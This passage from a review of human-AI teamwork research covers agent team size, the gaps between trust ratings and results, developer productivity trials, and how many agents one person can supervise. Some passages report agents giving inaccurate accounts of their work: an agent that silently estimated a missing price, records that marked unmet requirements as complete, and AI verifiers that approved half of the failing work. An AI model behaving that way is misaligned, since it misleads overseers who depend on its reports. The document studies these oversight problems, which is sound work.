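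The first AI's effect on success therefore varies by task. It doubled the score in the emergency game and lowered it in the steering task. *Collaborating with AI Agents* reports both gains and losses in an experiment where 2,310 people made advertisements. Teams of people and AI agents produced more per worker and wrote better text than all-human teams, but made worse images.

### The same person with one AI and with two

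A researcher can avoid swapping people for agents by keeping one person in the team throughout. Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues did this in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*, where 20 people played a game about a pandemic. Infected cities appeared on a map one at a time, and the player chose between two amounts of supplies for each city without knowing how many more would follow. The researchers scored how often the chosen amount was the one that would lead to the least damage overall.

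Participants first played alone, then spent half of the team rounds with one AI and half with two. The two AIs, neither of them a language model, were a small neural network that favoured large amounts and a statistical model that imitated how people had played in an earlier experiment. The neural network's reported confidence tended to match the quality of its choices.

| Team | How the team did |
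|---|---|
| One person and the neural network | Better than either member alone |
| One person and the human-like AI | Better than the person, worse than the AI |
| One person and both AIs | Usually better than its members, but worse than the human-like AI near the end |

Nijjar and colleagues show most of the values only in charts and report no statistical test comparing one AI with two. The earlier experiment, in which 20 other people worked with one AI at a time, suggests how large the benefit is. People made the best choice about 60% of the time and the AI about 65%, while the team reached roughly 80%.

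A second AI did not reliably add to that benefit, and the way the team combined its choices may explain why. Each member chose an amount and stated a confidence, and the team went with the amount that had the higher average confidence. For example, if the two AIs chose the larger amount with 60% and 70% confidence and the person chose the smaller with 80%, the team would go with the person's choice, because 80% is higher than the AIs' average of 65%. This rule works well if confident members tend to be right. The human-like AI was about as confident in its bad choices as people were in theirs, so adding it could lead the team to make more bad choices.

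The effect of adding a second AI therefore probably depended on which AI a person started with. Only the neural network's confidence reflected how likely it was to be right, and only people who started with the human-like AI gained it as a second partner. The published comparison averages the two cases, which could hide a benefit in one and a harm in the other.

Participants rated their trust only once, after playing with both AIs, so the study cannot show whether trust changed when a second AI joined. Median trust was 75% for the human-like AI and 65% for the neural network. The study also did not measure reliance, because the confidence rule determined the final choice and people never decided whether to follow the AIs.

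### Adding agents without people

Whether a second or third agent improves the result matters as much as the ratings. Experiments on teams made up entirely of AI agents show when an improvement is likely.

Extra agents save time only on the parts of a task that they can do at once. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the limit. If a share *p* of the work can be divided among *n* agents and the rest must happen in order, the team can finish at most

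1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

times as fast as a single agent.

| Share of the work that agents can divide | Two agents | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 times as fast | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared this limit with real teams of agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The agents wrote a mathematics library, built a data-analysis program or drew graphics in code. Larger teams generally saved more time on work they could divide, as the formula predicts, but how much they saved depended on the model. Adding agents to a task with a fixed order of steps will probably speed it up little, however good the agents are.

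Whether a team of agents does better work than one agent depends on how well the single agent does. Kim and colleagues compared one agent with a team of three (planner, executor and verifier) on 155 of their tasks, all running on Gemini 3 Flash. The team scored 0.5 points higher out of 100 on average, a difference that could be due to chance. It gained 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks where the single agent did worst and 8.8 on the next fifth, but lost between 6.8 and 10.1 points on the remaining tasks.

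Removing the verifier from the three-agent team raised the average score by 5.5 points. In further runs with a mix of models, verifiers approved 49% of the work that failed the automatic checks. They also sometimes rewrote work that was already nearly right.

More capable agents may have less to gain from a team. On another set of tasks of the same kind, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher as a team than alone. Claude Opus 4.7, which did best alone, gained only 2.2 points.

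Larger teams do not appear to be more creative either. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, asked teams for ideas on problems such as plastic waste and employees leaving a company. Five people rated each idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing where it came from, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a creativity score between 0 and 1. Ideas from three GPT-4.1 agents averaged 0.280 and ideas from six averaged 0.271, a difference that was not statistically significant. The larger teams' ideas were more novel but less useful. Human teams also did not improve with size, averaging 0.155 with three people and 0.142 with six.

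How the agents worked together mattered much more than how many there were. GPT-4.1 teams that did not discuss their ideas averaged 0.212, while those that repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with the old ones averaged 0.308. That gap is about ten times the one between three agents and six. GPT-4.1 teams in the best arrangement also outscored a single agent, 0.298 to 0.253. However, Hu and colleagues picked that arrangement from several after seeing the results, which tends to inflate the team's score.

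Extra agents also add little if they repeat what the others already know. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is named after the finding that people pulling on a rope each pull less hard as the group grows. It proposes a formula for how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence, fitted to a small trial run. As agents join, that number keeps growing in some teams but levels off in others.

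A standard statistical formula shows how a ceiling can arise. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *r*, then *n* agents provide as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three agents are equivalent to 1.5 independent agents and six to 1.7, and the total stays below 2 however many are added. Doubling such a team from three to six would give a person twice as many agents to follow but little more evidence.

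### What else changes with the number

Adding an agent also changes other factors, any of which could affect ratings or success. The table shows which factors each experiment kept the same.

| Study | Kept the same | Changed along with the number of AIs |
|---|---|---|
| *MindAgent* | One person, and the model directing the agents | The team's total ability and the person's share of the work |
| Yan and colleagues | Team size, discussion time, and how often each agent could write | The number of people |
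| Chen and colleagues | Group size, and the number of messages each person read | The number of people |
| Nguyen | The size of the imagined team | The number of people |
| Kim and colleagues (sessions with people) | The automatic scoring | The task, the person's role, and who took part |
| McNeese and colleagues | Team size, and the person's share of the work | The number of people, the team's total ability, and the amount of chat |
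| Nijjar and colleagues | One person | The mix of AIs, the person's say in the decision, and the chance of disagreement |

The team's total ability is the hardest of these to separate from the number of agents. Three agents in a kitchen can carry three pans at once, so a player may rate them more helpful because more soup gets made. A researcher could test this by comparing three agents with one agent that moves three times as fast. If players rated both teams alike, the extra capacity would explain the ratings. If the three agents seemed less predictable, their number would be the more likely cause. None of the experiments in the table made this comparison.

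Adding agents can also add messages, which take up a person's attention. The agents in the discussions run by Yan and colleagues checked the chat about every 25 seconds and wrote something half of the time, so one agent would post around 12 messages in 10 minutes and two agents around 24. Chen and colleagues avoided this because everyone read exactly one description per round, however many agents were in the group. In the emergency game, adding agents meant fewer messages, since each silent agent replaced someone who could chat.

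Adding teammates can lengthen waits even when every teammate is equally quick. Suppose an emergency needs one vehicle from each teammate, and each vehicle is equally likely to take any time from 10 to 20 seconds to arrive. The last vehicle arrives after 15 seconds on average with one teammate, 16.7 with two and 17.5 with three. A player might blame the agents for a delay that comes from needing more of them. McNeese and colleagues largely ruled this out, because the same emergencies needed the same vehicles regardless of who sent them.

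The person's share of the work usually shrinks as agents join. A player who handles a quarter of the orders instead of half may feel less useful, or may have more time to watch the agents and learn their habits. These effects would push ratings of predictability in different directions. In the emergency game, each player ran one of three services whether the other players were people or AIs, so a shrinking share of the work cannot have hidden a change in ratings between one AI and two. That makes the flat ratings there more informative than those in *MindAgent*, although the loss of a human teammate could still have hidden a change.

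Larger teams also have more chances to disagree. If people in the pandemic game were right 60% of the time, AIs were right 65% of the time, and their errors were independent, a person and one AI would choose differently in 47% of cases. With a second AI, at least one of the three would differ from the others in 70% of cases. In advice panels, a split vote changed people's behaviour far more than the size of the panel did. Among studies of teams, Yan and colleagues came closest to separating the effects of size and disagreement, by deciding in advance whether the agents would support people or challenge them.

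The effect of time spent with the agents can also be mistaken for an effect of their number. According to Schmutz and colleagues, trust in AI tends to decline over time because people expect too much of it at first. If everyone started with one agent, then moved to two and three, trust could fall for that reason alone. *MindAgent* randomized the order of its conditions to avoid this, but with 12 players the order would not have balanced out perfectly.

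## Why people's ratings and the team's results come apart

In the emergency game, adding the first AI teammate doubled the team's score, but ratings of team cognition fell by 31 points. In the pandemic game, which had two AIs, people put more trust in the one whose stated confidence predicted its choices less well. A manager who had only the ratings might have removed the AI from the emergency game and kept the wrong one in the pandemic game.

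Ratings can stand in for success only if the teams that people rate higher usually do better. This link can fail when people rate an agent poorly but follow it anyway, miss its errors, count its output without judging it, or misjudge how much time it saves. Most experiments on these problems did not vary the number of agents, so they can show how a gap between ratings and results arises but not whether it widens as a team grows.

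### Following an assistant despite a low rating

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked 123 students 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One question was how smooth the Earth would be compared with a billiard ball if both were the same size. Each question had two possible answers, and students got about half the questions right. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant running on GPT-4.5 and answered again. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for. After each conversation, the student saw the correct answer.

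In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time with some students, half of the time with others, and never with the rest. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's first answer to a question the student had been unsure about. The assistant was right in this conversation for about half of the students, regardless of its earlier track record.

A second experiment was the same, except that its 128 students never saw the correct answers. The table shows how often students ended up with the assistant's answer in the last conversation and how they rated its reliability, meaning how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation.

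| Assistant's record | Followed, correct answers shown | Followed, not shown | Reliability out of 7, shown | Reliability out of 7, not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Students who had seen the assistant fail four times in a row rated it 2.5, yet 61% of them switched to its answer. These figures conflict less than they seem to, partly because some students would switch by chance. How often they might do so depends on their confidence, from never if they are certain of their own answer to half of the time if they have no idea. From the students' stated confidence, Jones and colleagues calculated that about 40% would switch by chance. The rating also asked about real situations, where a wrong answer can do harm, whereas the students earned nothing for being right.

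Given what the students knew, following the assistant was still unlikely to lead them to the right answer. Suppose a person at first considers every level of accuracy equally likely, then sees an assistant give four wrong answers out of four. A standard formula then puts the chance that its next answer is right at (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or one in six. The students could not know that the researchers had made the last piece of advice right for half of them.

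Feedback caused the difference between the two experiments. A third experiment confirmed this by randomly assigning only some of its 420 students to see the correct answers. This time, the last question was one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Among students who talked with the assistant and saw the correct answers, 67% gave up their own answer if the assistant had always been right before, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

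Feedback therefore protected students from the bad assistant but made them more vulnerable to a rare mistake by the good one. A player in the kitchen gets feedback within seconds, when the soup burns, while a supervisor of coding agents may not learn of a fault until weeks later, if at all.

Even without feedback, students noticed some of the errors. In the second experiment, they rated the always-right assistant as wrong less often than the other two but followed all three about equally, so their ratings reflected the assistants' quality better than their behaviour did.

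Reliance also started high. In a fourth experiment, people who disagreed with a GPT-5 adviser in their first conversation took its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. Each person had only one adviser, but if the same happens in teams, people may rely on each new agent before seeing how well it performs.

### Errors in plausible plans

People cannot rate an agent lower for an error they do not notice. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people an assistant that wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than those of 2026. The researchers chose six tasks, three where the assistant's plan was flawed and three where it was sound.

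Participants were in one of four groups, depending on whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct the assistant's actions as it carried the plan out. At each stage, they said whether they trusted the assistant to reach the correct outcome. The table covers the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions. The trust figures are derived from the published scores for how often trust matched the quality of the plan.

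| Task | Assistant's plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set an alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

Trust in the plans hardly varied, while success ranged from 0% to 98%. On average, these people trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant took only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. The plan covered everything the person had asked for, so the mistake was easy to overlook.

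The trip to Japan failed for another reason. The plan was sound, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and nobody could have found that error by reading the plan.

Contrary to their expectations, He and colleagues found no evidence that taking part in the work helped people judge the assistant better. In all four groups, trust in the plan matched its quality about half the time. The groups also gave similar answers to a trust questionnaire, including its questions on understanding and predictability.

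Taking part did change the results, for better and worse:

- **Editing the plan** repaired some of the flawed currency plans, and 10% to 13% of those tasks then succeeded. But people also spoiled sound plans. The alarm task succeeded 89% to 95% of the time when they left the plan alone, and 75% to 82% of the time when they could edit it.
- **Correcting the actions** raised success on the trip from about 5% to just over 20%, because some people noticed the unsuitable itinerary.

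These effects mostly cancelled out. Across the six tasks, the assistant reached the correct result 54% of the time on its own and 56% of the time when people could change both the plan and the actions.

People's confidence was a poor guide to these results. The group that could change nothing was the most confident, although its results were about average. Those who took part in planning found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and were less confident in the plan. Overall, their involvement made little difference to the results, but comparing the groups by confidence would have suggested that it made them worse.

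### More output without better results

A person who cannot easily judge quality may judge productivity by how much the team produces. *Collaborating with AI Agents* shows how misleading this could be. Ju and Aral randomly paired each participant with another person or a GPT-4o agent. The pairs had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They could chat, write text, and choose or generate images in a shared workspace, and the agent could do everything except submit an ad. The February 2026 version analyses 2,234 participants, after excluding human pairs in which one partner dropped out.

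People with an AI partner submitted 50% more ads each than people with a human partner. By a rough calculation from the published totals, though, they made fewer ads per team, with about six for a person and an agent compared with about eight for two people.

Other people then rated the ads on a 7-point scale. They rated the text 0.33 points higher and the images 0.13 points lower in ads from people with an AI partner. They were about equally likely to say they would click on either kind. The ads made with AI also had more similar wording, so variety grew less than the number of ads did.

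Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social media platform X, which displayed them 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well. One kind of team produced better text, which brought slightly more clicks, and the other produced better images, which slightly lowered the cost of each click.

Both advantages were small. The ads received about 153 clicks per 100,000 displays. An extra point of text quality was associated with about 7 more clicks, so the text advantage of the teams with AI would correspond to about 2 more.

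No one in the experiment worked alone, so it cannot show how much the agent added to what one person would have done. Ju and Aral did not ask people how productive they felt. The results show that a count of ads would have been a poor measure of success, but not that participants used it as one.

A similar gap appears in whole companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. They estimated the effects of AI coding tools from differences in when firms adopted them. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the output of finished software rose less. With agents, one reason was that colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for changes.

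### Misjudging the time saved

People can also be wrong about whether AI makes them faster. The best-known evidence is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Most of those who used AI worked with the code editor Cursor and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

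The table applies the average results to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists and machine-learning experts | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 71 minutes |

The developers believed that AI had shortened their tasks by 20%, but it had lengthened them by 19%. The plausible range for the slowdown is 2% to 39%, so even the low end contradicts their belief that AI had saved them time.

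The measured times were the developers' own reports of how long they had spent on each task, so these reports contradicted their overall impression. One possible reason is that nobody did the same task twice. To estimate the time saved, developers had to imagine how long each task would have taken without AI, and it is easy to overestimate that time when the task now feels effortless.

The slowdown is a historical result, from experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second study, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took about 4% less, but either figure could be due to chance.

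The true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The study therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged some people from taking part.

People still report larger gains than researchers can confirm. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, half of whom regularly used the coding agent Claude Code. The median participant reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

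Both answers could be honest. Someone who uses AI to build a chart in 10 minutes instead of two hours has worked 12 times as fast, but may never have made the chart without AI because it was not worth two hours of work. The researchers could not check most answers against real output. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. The researchers could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

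METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have lowered their estimates because they remembered the 2025 trial, and they may have lowered them too much.

A newer method times people on a fixed task instead of asking them to imagine working without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent up to eight hours of active work making the same program run faster, using a randomly assigned model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot did not compare AI with no AI, but researchers could use the same design to compare one agent with three.

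### What several agents could add

Each of these gaps could widen as a team gains agents, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect.

Credit and blame become harder to assign as agents are added. When a person works with one agent and the agent's part of the job fails, the person knows which agent to trust less. With several agents, the person may not know which one caused a failure. If each agent independently makes an error on 10% of tasks and a single error ruins the result, a team with three agents will fail on about 27% of tasks.

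| AI teammates | Chance that the result fails | Chance that a particular agent made an error, if the result failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 3 | 27% | 37% |
| 5 | 41% | 24% |

A person with five agents would see failures about four times as often but learn much less about any one agent from each failure. If all the agents took part in every task and the person saw only the final results, they could not tell which agent was the weak one, even from a long record. Jones and colleagues showed that people need feedback to adjust their reliance on one assistant. That result and the arithmetic above suggest that people adjust less well when the feedback covers a whole team.

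In the gauge experiments, which tested a related step, people seemed to judge simple automated aids as a group even though they could check each one separately. People who see only a shared result have even less information about each agent. A log of each agent's work could help if they have time to read it.

Players can misjudge the cause of a success in the same way. If a kitchen fills more orders after a third agent joins, the player may credit the new agent for an improvement that came from the player's own practice.

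A team also looks busier as it gains agents. The designers who used CrafTeam received more than 140 ideas in each round, but similar concepts kept recurring. Even one agent can have this effect. In the advertising experiment, people with an AI partner sent 62% more messages than people with a human partner but made 62% fewer direct edits to the text.

A player who sees three agents moving around may feel that the team is getting a lot done, even if two of them are waiting for the same stove. None of these experiments tested whether people mistake such activity for progress. Researchers could test this by having agents post more updates without doing more work, then checking whether productivity ratings rise.

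Time is especially hard to judge when agents work in parallel. In the second METR study, some developers had trouble reporting how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while waiting for an agent. The researchers considered the times unreliable for developers who used several agents at once.

Suppose a developer starts three agents on separate tasks at 9:00 and spends 20 minutes on each. All three tasks are finished at 11:00. Without AI, each would have taken an hour.

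| How the developer counts time | Without AI | With three agents | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| From start to finish of one task | 1 hour | 2 hours | Half as fast |
| From start to finish of all three tasks | 3 hours | 2 hours | 1.5 times as fast |
| Time spent working on all three tasks | 3 hours | 1 hour | 3 times as fast |

All three answers are correct, but the last one describes the team's productivity only if the developer does something useful with the spare hour. This measurement problem also exists with one agent, though it is then easier to track which task the time belongs to.

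In a larger team, everyone may also leave the checking to someone else. People did something similar with Team Agent, staying silent because it had already answered a colleague's request for help. In *TeamBench*, people approved the work of two agents in 16 of 17 sessions, although few of the results passed every check. Both studies observed people, but neither compared one agent with several.

An AI agent that checks work may give people more reassurance than it should. The AI verifiers in *TeamBench* approved 49% of the work that failed the automatic checks. Suppose 30% of an agent's results are faulty, and a person checking them catches four-fifths of the faulty results and accepts all the sound ones. About 8% of the accepted results will be faulty. If a verifier like those in *TeamBench* replaces the person and also accepts all the sound results, that figure rises to 17%.

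The person would have less work and might reasonably feel that the team had become more careful. Results would be best, at about 4%, if the person and the verifier both checked and missed different faults. It is again an inference that people check less when another agent has already checked, and that they rate the team more highly for it.

### What ratings can still tell

People's opinions of a team matter in their own right, because a team they refuse to work with will not achieve much. The second METR study suggests that attitudes strongly affect use, since some developers turned down paid work because they would have had to do half of it without AI. In the survey, the median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers that figure weak evidence, and neither study tracked whether individuals who gave higher ratings kept using AI for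 longer.

Continued use doesn't prove that AI is helping. AI slowed down the developers in the first trial, but they thought it had helped them and presumably would have chosen to keep using it.

Developers in the second METR study may still have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they were wrong about how much. They predicted how much time it would save on each task before they knew whether they could use it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's analysis of the study's data, estimates a speed-up of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 6% across all tasks.

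People's ratings also become more accurate once they have seen what an agent does. In the planning experiment, 89% of the people who could change nothing trusted the flawed currency plan, but only 52% trusted the outcome after the assistant had carried it out. Across all tasks, the quality of the plan correlated more strongly with trust in the outcome (0.26) than with trust in the plan itself (0.06). But among the people who could change nothing, more than 60% of those who got a wrong result for the trip to Japan still trusted it.

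Ratings also depend on how the question is worded. Students who saw the correct answers rated the always-right and half-right assistants almost the same for reliability, at 4.1 and 3.9. When Jones and colleagues asked how often the assistant had said something incorrect, these students gave ratings of 3.0 for the always-right assistant, 4.6 for the half-right one and 5.6 for the always-wrong one. Students who never saw the correct answers gave 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0, so they could distinguish the always-right assistant from the other two, but not the half-right one from the always-wrong one.

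## How many agents one person can follow

A developer who runs three coding agents at once can forget what each one is doing, or miss that one has stopped to ask a question. One explanation is that human attention is limited, so everyone will struggle beyond a certain number of agents. Another is that the tools are poorly designed, and better ones would let the same person follow more agents.

A single coding agent can write six to nine times as fast as a person can read, which supports the idea of a limit on how many agents one person can follow. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, while an average adult reads about 5.

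The same figures also support the case for better design. Nobody can read everything that even one agent writes, so people already depend on summaries, logs and alerts, which vary in quality. Airline pilots can follow altitude, speed and radio messages at once because cockpit instruments do much of the tracking.

Both explanations could be right. A person may have a fixed amount of attention, while the amount each agent needs depends on the agent and the tools.

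### Fan-out

Research on robots provides a formula for this. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined **fan-out** as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once:

fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again.

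Suppose a coding agent works for 20 minutes, and a person then needs 5 minutes to review the result and give new instructions. The person has time for four other agents during those 20 minutes, so the fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5.

With five agents, the person would have no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, four agents would keep the person busy 80% of the time and three agents 60%, so three may be a more realistic limit.

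The original formula also assumes that agents never have to wait for attention. Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each interaction involves 5 minutes of waiting, the fan-out falls from five to 20/(5 + 5) + 1 = 3.

An agent may wait because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help, or because the person is busy with another agent. The formula counts both kinds of waiting as time the person loses. This makes sense when the person has overlooked an agent, but may be too pessimistic when an agent is queuing, because the person is doing useful work in the meantime.

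In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, unnoticed problems caused most of the drones' waiting time. Twelve people, most with some military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on missions to destroy air defences. Waits due to unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits due to queues. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in a session with 7 events that required new plans, and 72% in a session with 13.

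Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the display design. It still fell by 36% when the drones armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another display warned of busy periods and recommended schedule changes to avoid them. People who used it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

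This is some evidence that display design matters, and that a tool meant to help can make things worse. But only three people used each display. Everyone supervised four drones, so the experiment did not test how many a person could manage.

### What the formula leaves out

Neglect time depends on the person as well as the agent. Olsen and Goodrich found that people who trusted a robot less left it alone for less time. If a distrustful developer checks the agent in the example after 10 minutes instead of 20, the fan-out falls from five to three. A developer who trusts the agent too much might leave it for an hour and appear able to manage 13 agents, even if the agent goes wrong after 20 minutes.

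Developers differ in how much freedom they give their agents. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in how independently they let agents work, while the type of work, such as testing or planning, accounted for only 2%.

The formula also doesn't measure the quality of the review. Someone who glances at each result for one minute has a fan-out of 21, and someone who approves everything unread has no limit. Under the formula, the quick approvals in *TeamBench* would count as a high capacity for supervision.

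A higher fan-out doesn't necessarily mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time. If the coding agent took 40 minutes over the same task instead of 20, one person could supervise nine agents instead of five. The person would still review 12 tasks an hour, so the nine slow agents would finish no more than the five fast ones.

Interactions may also take longer as the team grows, because the person has to choose which agent to help and remember what it was doing. If every agent after the first added one minute to each interaction, the fan-out in the example would fall from five to three. Olsen and Goodrich thought recovering this context was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. They expected the problem to be worse when the robots had different abilities, since the person must also switch between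 mental models. They proposed better design, such as displaying information the person would otherwise have to remember.

Interaction time is hard to measure because people spend much of it thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore calculated interaction effort from the fan-out they had measured. Such estimates can help compare two interfaces, but they cannot be used to test the formula used to calculate them.

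Fan-out describes a supervisor's work better than a teammate's. A player in the kitchen cannot ignore the agents for 20 minutes, because they may block the stove at any moment. The formula also assumes that the agents work independently, so it leaves out the time spent resolving conflicts between them.

### Finding an agent's errors

A clearer display of what an agent did could make reviews shorter or better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested several displays in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse the web and run code.

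In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at the same time. It had to add a pizza to an online order, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Participants could see the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

Among the attempts that finished, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations were wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer. Most participants found the record of the agent's work too long or repetitive, which made it hard to return to a task after looking away.

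In the second study, participants judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct, using three kinds of summary:

- **Flowchart:** a diagram of the steps the agent took.
- **Citation:** a short written justification with links to screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what the task required, and a list of assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers that people judged correctly | Average time per task |
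|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show sensible steps without revealing that the agent carried one out badly. But each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so some of the differences between them may be due to how hard the errors were to find.

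The third study used new participants and a fairer comparison. Each person judged four answers with the original display and four with a new one, and half of the answers were wrong. The new display linked a checklist of requirements and assumptions to the full record of the agent's work.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
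| Average time when people correctly rejected an answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people correctly rejected an answer, out of 7 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not help people catch more errors. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly only because people wrongly rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the new one.

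People were also more confident when they were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed, because the checklist also showed a tick when the agent's record wrongly described a requirement as complete.

The differences in time and confidence are uncertain because there were so few participants, but they illustrate how fan-out could be misleading. If every review took 230 seconds instead of 271, a person could supervise six agents that each worked for 20 minutes, up from five. The person would still miss the same share of errors in each review, so they would miss more errors in total.

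### Running several coding agents at once

First-hand accounts suggest that review is the hardest part of working with several coding agents. In *New trend*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who at first doubted that running several agents would help because even one agent's work was hard to review. Willison later found more tasks that agents could do in the background, but could still review only one significant change at a time. Another programmer, Armin Ronacher, told Gergely that he now ran parallel agents less often because his mind could review only so much.

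In *Your parallel Agent limit*, a first-hand account, Osmani (2026) puts his own limit at three or four agents. With four, he has to keep four mental models and decide separately how far to trust each agent. He finds it tiring to know that any of them could be going wrong unnoticed. After too many hours of this, he writes, a person may stop reviewing carefully and just accept the output, which "feels like productivity".

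Osmani's limit also depends on the work. He finds two agents working on new design problems more tiring than four doing well-defined updates, and recommends narrowing each agent's task before reducing the number of agents. This is one person's experience, but it fits the view that the number of agents matters less than what they are doing.

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel agents at a research organisation within Microsoft. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at once, and each participant's maximum was between three and eight. One participant also described giving small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. People can therefore start many more agents than they usually choose to follow, at least when the tasks do not overlap.

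All 14 participants found that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. One could not remember what they had told an agent in another window. Others discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer, the same kind of unnoticed delay that Cummings and Mitchell found with drones. Another participant spent longer reconciling two agents' changes to the same code than it would have taken to do the tasks one after the other.

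Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that addresses these problems. It plans which tasks can run at the same time, keeps a record of each session, and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at their busiest moment. They also reported that keeping track of the agents took less effort, and 14 of the 16 preferred it to their usual tools.

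However, the tool did not significantly improve how much control participants felt they had, or how successful they felt at redirecting the agents. Better design can therefore help a person keep track of more agents, but this trial provides no good evidence that it also helps people steer them. The tasks were also too short to show whether people could keep up the faster pace all day.

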